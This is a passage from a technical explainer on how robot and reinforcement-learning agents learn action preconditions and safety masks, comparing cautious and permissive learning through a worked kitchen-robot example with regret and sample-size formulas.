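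If the correct precondition is among the candidates, the cautious mask never wrongly allows the action and the permissive mask never wrongly blocks it. Here, the cautious mask is probably wrong to block lighting the hob with the door closed, and the permissive mask is probably wrong to allow lighting it under an empty kettle. Thresholding the probability can produce a mask that is less strict than the cautious one and stricter than the permissive one, but the threshold of 0.952 calculated earlier for `light_hob` gives the same entries as the cautious mask.

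The 0.10 in the third row expresses uncertainty about the rule itself, not the fraction of dry kettles that survive. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose gripper may have a fault. If it does, every attempt to lift a heavy ball fails; otherwise every attempt succeeds. A single attempt therefore shows whether the fault exists, and repeating a failed attempt doesn't help.

The same weights can rate a whole plan. Its robustness is the total probability of the candidate models in which it reaches its goal:

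R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over the candidates Dᵢ in which plan π succeeds

With an empty kettle on the hob and the door closed, the plan "`light_hob`, `pour`" has a robustness of 0.08, and putting `fill` first raises it to 0.80. The paper's own example is a plan with two actions. The first achieves the goal unless it has a marked precondition that is false at the start, and the second may also achieve the goal. The plan fails only if the precondition is real and the second action does not achieve the goal, so with all weights at 0.5 its robustness is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Raising the precondition's weight to 0.9 lowers the robustness to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

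### Learning from successful executions

Recordings of people or robots doing the task can replace the modeller's guesses about preconditions. Safe action model learning, the method in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, keeps every condition that was true each time the action was taken and removes the rest.

Suppose the kitchen software also records a sixth predicate, `daylight`, and has three recordings of somebody lighting the hob:

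| Recording | `on_hob` | `has_water` | `lit` | `boiled` | `door_open` | `daylight` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | false | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | false | false | false | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true | true | true |

The predicates `boiled` and `door_open` took both values, so neither can be part of the precondition. The learned precondition is `on_hob`, `has_water`, "not `lit`" and `daylight`. The first two are correct. "Not `lit`" is unnecessary but harmless, since a burning hob doesn't need lighting. `daylight` is wrong, and it stops the robot from boiling water after dark.

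The method guarantees that the robot can execute every action the learned model allows, and that the action has the predicted result. A real precondition was true every time the action succeeded, so the method never removes it from the learned list. Any state that satisfies the learned list therefore also satisfies the real preconditions.

The method can miss an effect of an action without predicting the wrong result. Suppose lighting the hob also switches on an extractor fan, but the fan was already running in every recording. The method doesn't learn this effect, but it does make a running fan a precondition for lighting the hob, so the missing effect can never cause a wrong prediction.

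The number of recordings needed depends on how often the learned model may fail to find a plan. The paper proves that the following number m is enough:

m ≥ (2 ln v) · (|A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of state variables, and v is the largest number of values a variable can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model is then good enough to solve a new task with probability at least 1 − ε. The kitchen has six actions and six true-or-false predicates, so for ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives 2,314 recordings.

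That figure is for the worst case, and benchmarks have required far fewer recordings. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extends the method to action schemas with parameters, so a recording of a steel kettle also provides evidence about a copper one. The number of recordings the theory requires does not depend on the number of objects. In experiments on twelve planning-competition domains, the program learned the correct model from at most two recorded runs per domain.

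Pooling objects in this way assumes that the types and predicates capture every difference that matters. If an electric kettle with a plastic base also has the type `kettle`, and no predicate represents the base's material, a mask learned from recordings of steel kettles will allow the agent to put the electric one over a flame.

### The cost of caution

Given the recordings, `daylight` might be a real precondition, so even a better algorithm could not safely drop it. Juba and colleagues prove that no model guaranteed to be safe from the same recordings allows more than the one their method learns. Removing `daylight` requires new information, such as one recording of somebody lighting the hob at night.

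Such a condition does little damage if the robot's work resembles the recordings. Let q be the share of lightings that happen at night. The chance that m independent recordings include no night lighting is (1 − q)ᵐ, so `daylight` wrongly blocks a later lighting with probability q(1 − q)ᵐ. For 200 recordings, this is at most 0.18% for any q, because the recordings almost certainly include a night lighting unless such lightings are rare, in which case the robot seldom needs one. The formula for m uses the same reasoning.

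This reasoning fails if the recordings cover only office hours but the robot works around the clock. The mask then blocks every lighting action after dark, and more recordings from office hours don't help. Designers should therefore deliberately vary the recording conditions, including those that seem irrelevant.

Mordoch and colleagues extended the method to conditional effects, which occur only in some states. In their example, a flu medicine causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. Their algorithm blocks an action in any state where it might have an effect that the recordings have not ruled out. The number of recordings it needs grows exponentially with the number of conditions that can jointly trigger an effect, and they proved that no safe method avoids this growth.

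Mordoch and colleagues used six planning domains to test an algorithm that learns preconditions. In one domain, planners using the learned preconditions solved no test problems. In the other five, the preconditions allowed at least 99% of the applicable actions in the recorded states and no inapplicable ones. Planners still solved only 25% of the test problems in one of these five domains and 16% in another, mostly because they ran out of time or memory. Mordoch and colleagues suggest that the learned preconditions were too complex for the planners. A mask could probably use these models more easily than a planner can, because it only evaluates preconditions in the current state.

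### Recordings that contain harm

The guarantee covers only whether the robot can execute an action, not whether the action is harmless. A single recording of someone lighting the hob under an empty kettle therefore removes `has_water` from the preconditions.

Collecting more recordings makes this more likely. Suppose one lighting in 500 happens under an empty kettle. The chance of at least one such case is 33% among 200 recordings and 99% among the 2,314 recordings from the formula. The large collection that removes excess conditions such as `daylight` therefore tends to remove the safety condition too.

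Misread sensors have the same effect. The method assumes the recordings contain no errors, so a single wrong reading can permanently remove a correct condition. If the software wrongly reads a full kettle as empty in 2% of recordings, the method has a 98% chance of removing `has_water` within 200 recordings. Engineers could require several contradicting recordings before removing a condition, but the guarantee would no longer apply in its original form.

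Somebody therefore has to find the harmful executions and either leave them out or label them as failures. This is easy when the recording shows the damage, such as a burnt-out kettle, but harder when the damage appears only after the recording ends, for example when a person leaves the kitchen with the hob lit.

### Combining successes and failures

Only a failure can show that a condition is necessary. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* uses both successes and failures to maintain a cautious and a permissive version of each precondition. The cautious version starts with every possible condition and drops those that were false when the action succeeded. The permissive version starts empty. After a failure, it gains a condition that was false at the time and is still on the cautious list, because an unmet condition must have caused the failure.

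After the three recordings above, the cautious list for `light_hob` is `on_hob`, `has_water`, "not `lit`" and `daylight`. Suppose the engineers add a recording of a ruined kettle and label it a failure. The kettle was on the hob, the hob was off and it was daytime. Of the four conditions, only `has_water` was false, so it must be a precondition.

If the accident had happened at night, both `has_water` and `daylight` would have been false. The algorithm would then keep two permissive versions, one requiring water and the other daylight, and the permissive mask would block `light_hob` only in states where both predicates are false. After one successful lighting at night with a full kettle, the algorithm would remove `daylight` from the cautious list and discard the permissive version that requires it.

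The two masks divide the states into three groups. The evidence shows that the action is applicable where both masks allow it and inapplicable where both block it. Where only the permissive mask allows it, the evidence doesn't settle whether the action is applicable. The paper proves that the two versions converge on the correct model given enough examples, if the state observations are complete and correct and the precondition is a plain list of conditions.

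### Starting from a permissive model

Cautious learning never has to try an undecided action, but it depends on someone else to supply examples of that action succeeding. In *Optimistic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Using Symbolic Model Estimates* (2023), Sreedharan and Katz argue that this is often a bad trade-off. They accept that an agent needs a safe model when a failed action could leave it stuck or cause harm, or when the learned model is its only source of information. But many reinforcement learning agents train in a simulator or in an environment where mistakes do no lasting damage. Sreedharan and Katz consider pessimism a hindrance in these settings because it can rule out plans that would have worked.

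The program begins with a model in which no action has preconditions and every action makes every statement true. A planner generates ten different plans for reaching the goal, the agent tries them, and the program corrects the model after each attempt. If an action fails, the program infers that at least one statement that was false at the time must be a precondition.

Suppose a kitchen simulator ends the run whenever a kettle burns out. After `light_hob` fails in s₁, where `has_water`, `lit` and `boiled` are all false, the program records each of the three as a possible precondition. The model now allows the action wherever at least one of them is true. If the robot later lights the hob successfully in s₂, where `has_water` is true but the other two are false, the program drops `lit` and `boiled` and keeps only `has_water`.

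At every stage, the model allows every sequence of actions that reaches the goal in the environment. Sreedharan and Katz prove that the program therefore finds such a sequence if one exists, provided that the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states, and that the planner always finds a plan when the model allows one.

The baseline was Q-learning with random exploration. A second version of the program used a person's hints about which actions share a schema, so that what it learned about one block applied to all blocks. The agents received a reward only at the goal. They had ten minutes per problem, or 30 in MiniGrid.

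| Domain | Problems | Solved by Q-learning | Solved by the program | Solved by the program with shared schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Controlling an elevator | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Picking up objects | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| MiniGrid | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without shared schemas, the program did only moderately better than random exploration, so most of its success came from generalising across objects. Two other baselines, one that rewards visits to new states and one that learns in a hierarchy, solved none of the problems they attempted.

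The method belongs in a simulator because it needs so many attempts. In the elevator problems, the best version took between 67,000 and 89,000 steps to reach the goal, which took less than 40 seconds in simulation. A kitchen robot that needs a minute per step would take more than six weeks and could damage many kettles.

In a later experiment, Sreedharan and Katz reused a model learned on a small grid for larger ones. On an 8×8 grid, this cut the number of steps from about 368,000 to 143,000. At first the reused models had done much worse, because the program set aside actions that had failed often, including useful ones. Many failures in the wrong states had in effect given these useful actions an unnecessary precondition. The problem went away when the program reconsidered the set-aside actions more often.

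### The minimum cost of learning a mask

Reboul and colleagues calculated how much reward an agent must lose while it learns an unknown mask. In their model, described earlier, an action is valid if a weighted sum of d known numbers, its score, is positive, and the agent has to infer the weights from its attempts. It keeps every set of weights that fits the scores it has seen, and sorts the pairs of state and action into three groups:

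- certified valid, if the score is positive for every set of weights that fits
- certified invalid, if the score is negative for every set that fits
- undecided, in all other cases

They measure an agent's loss by its regret, which is the total reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the mask from the start. For runs of H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, they prove that some task exists on which the worst-case regret of any algorithm over T runs is at least

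(H / 4) · min{T, d − 1}

With H = 100 and d = 11, the bound is 25 · min{T, 10}. It grows by 25 points per run until the tenth run, then stays at 250.

The task in the proof resembles a room with d − 1 doors, here ten. Only one door is valid, the agent must choose a door in its first step, and a wrong choice ends the run with no reward. Each failure rules out only the door the agent tried. If the valid door is equally likely to be any of the ten, even the best agent tries 4.5 wrong doors on average and loses 450 points. The bound of 250 is lower because the last steps of the proof simplify the formula.

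Their algorithm, version-space optimism, tries an undecided action as soon as it might lead to the highest reward. Its regret is at most H · min{T, d}, or 1,100 points in the example, which is within a constant factor of the lower bound.

A cautious agent would do much worse by this measure. No door is certified valid at the start, so it would never choose one and would lose all 100 points in every run. After 100 runs its regret would be 10,000, although it would never have tried an invalid door.

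The second algorithm can postpone a test until the agent has collected most of its reward. It chooses tests by calculating the smallest bonus that, if given for reaching an undecided action, would make a test as attractive as the best result still possible. Postponing doesn't help with the ten doors, because the agent has to choose a door before it can earn any reward.

These bounds assume that a mistake loses only one run, after which the environment resets. For the kitchen robot, 4.5 wrong choices could mean four or five ruined kettles, which a manufacturer might accept during development. The same number would be unacceptable if a wrong choice could poison the people in the next room.

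### Masks that change over time

A correct mask may become wrong when the environment changes, for example after somebody installs a stronger burner. Reboul and colleagues model such changes as a series of tasks, each with its own fixed mask, and assume the weights move by at most a known distance ρ between tasks. The agent keeps what it has learned but widens its set of possible weights by ρ in every direction before the next task.

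After this step, only some actions remain certified. If the vector describing a pair has length 1, the pair's score can change by at most ρ. With ρ = 0.13, an action with a known score of 0.30 will still score at least 0.17, so it remains certified valid. An action with a score of 0.05 could now score anywhere from −0.08 to 0.18, so it becomes undecided again and the agent may have to test it.

In simulations with 1,000 randomly generated tasks, agents that kept this information lost less reward than agents that started from scratch. Even incomplete knowledge of the old mask helped. In a series of five tasks, the algorithm that plans its tests stayed ahead of version-space optimism, and its lead grew with each task.

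The certificates depend on the assumed value of ρ. If the actual change exceeds ρ, the correct weights may lie outside the agent's set, and the agent may certify an invalid action as valid. Engineers who replace the burner should therefore discard the certificates for `light_hob` instead of relying on a distance estimated for ordinary wear.

### Choosing caution or permission for each action

The kitchen robot doesn't need the same rule for every action. Suppose it is uncertain whether an action needs a particular condition. Let p be the probability that the action is harmless without it, C₁ the cost of the harm otherwise, C₀ the cost of each wrong block and N the number of future occasions on which the question will arise. If the mask always blocks the action, the expected cost is pNC₀. If the robot tries the action once and then knows the answer, the expected cost is (1 − p)C₁. Trying is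 cheaper when

p > C₁ / (C₁ + N·C₀)

With the earlier costs of 20 and 1 for `light_hob`, the threshold for a single occasion is still 0.952. For 100 occasions it drops to 0.167, because one attempt can prevent 100 wrong blocks. The next table uses invented probabilities and costs, with N = 100.

| Doubtful condition | p | C₁ | C₀ | Expected cost of one attempt | Expected cost of always blocking |
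|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `daylight` for `light_hob` | 0.99 | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 99 |
| `has_water` for `light_hob` | 0.10 | 20 | 1 | 18 | 10 |
| `door_open` for `light_hob` | 0.80 | 10,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 80 |
| `boiled` for `turn_off` | 0.99 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.0001 | 1,980 |

The robot should light the hob once at night to see what happens, and it should be free to turn the hob off at any time. It should not test the hob with a dry kettle or with the door closed. The door is probably irrelevant, but burning gas in an unventilated room can produce carbon monoxide.

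The formula works poorly for actions that could cause irreversible harm. If the penalty for the harm is 10 million, p would have to exceed 0.99999, and nobody can estimate the probability of a modelling error that precisely. The formula also assumes that one attempt shows whether the action is harmful, but some damage builds up slowly. The mask should keep blocking such actions until the designers have better evidence than an attempt by the robot.

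Asking a person is often the way to get that evidence with the smallest penalty. If each question carries a penalty of 0.5 points for the person's time, asking has a smaller penalty than either alternative for both `has_water` and `door_open`. The software can treat the answer like a recorded success or failure, so the choice of question matters for the same reason as before. If the person says the hob can be lit at night with the door closed, the software can remove both `daylight` and `door_open` from the cautious list. If the person says it can't, the answer doesn't show which of them the action requires, so the next question should change only one.

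Designers can settle many more questions with a simulator, but only about harms that somebody has built into it. If the kitchen simulator doesn't model carbon monoxide, the robot will light the hob behind a closed door thousands of times without an accident, and the software will remove `door_open` from the cautious list. Designers should therefore accept a simulated success as evidence only if the simulator would have shown the harm in question.
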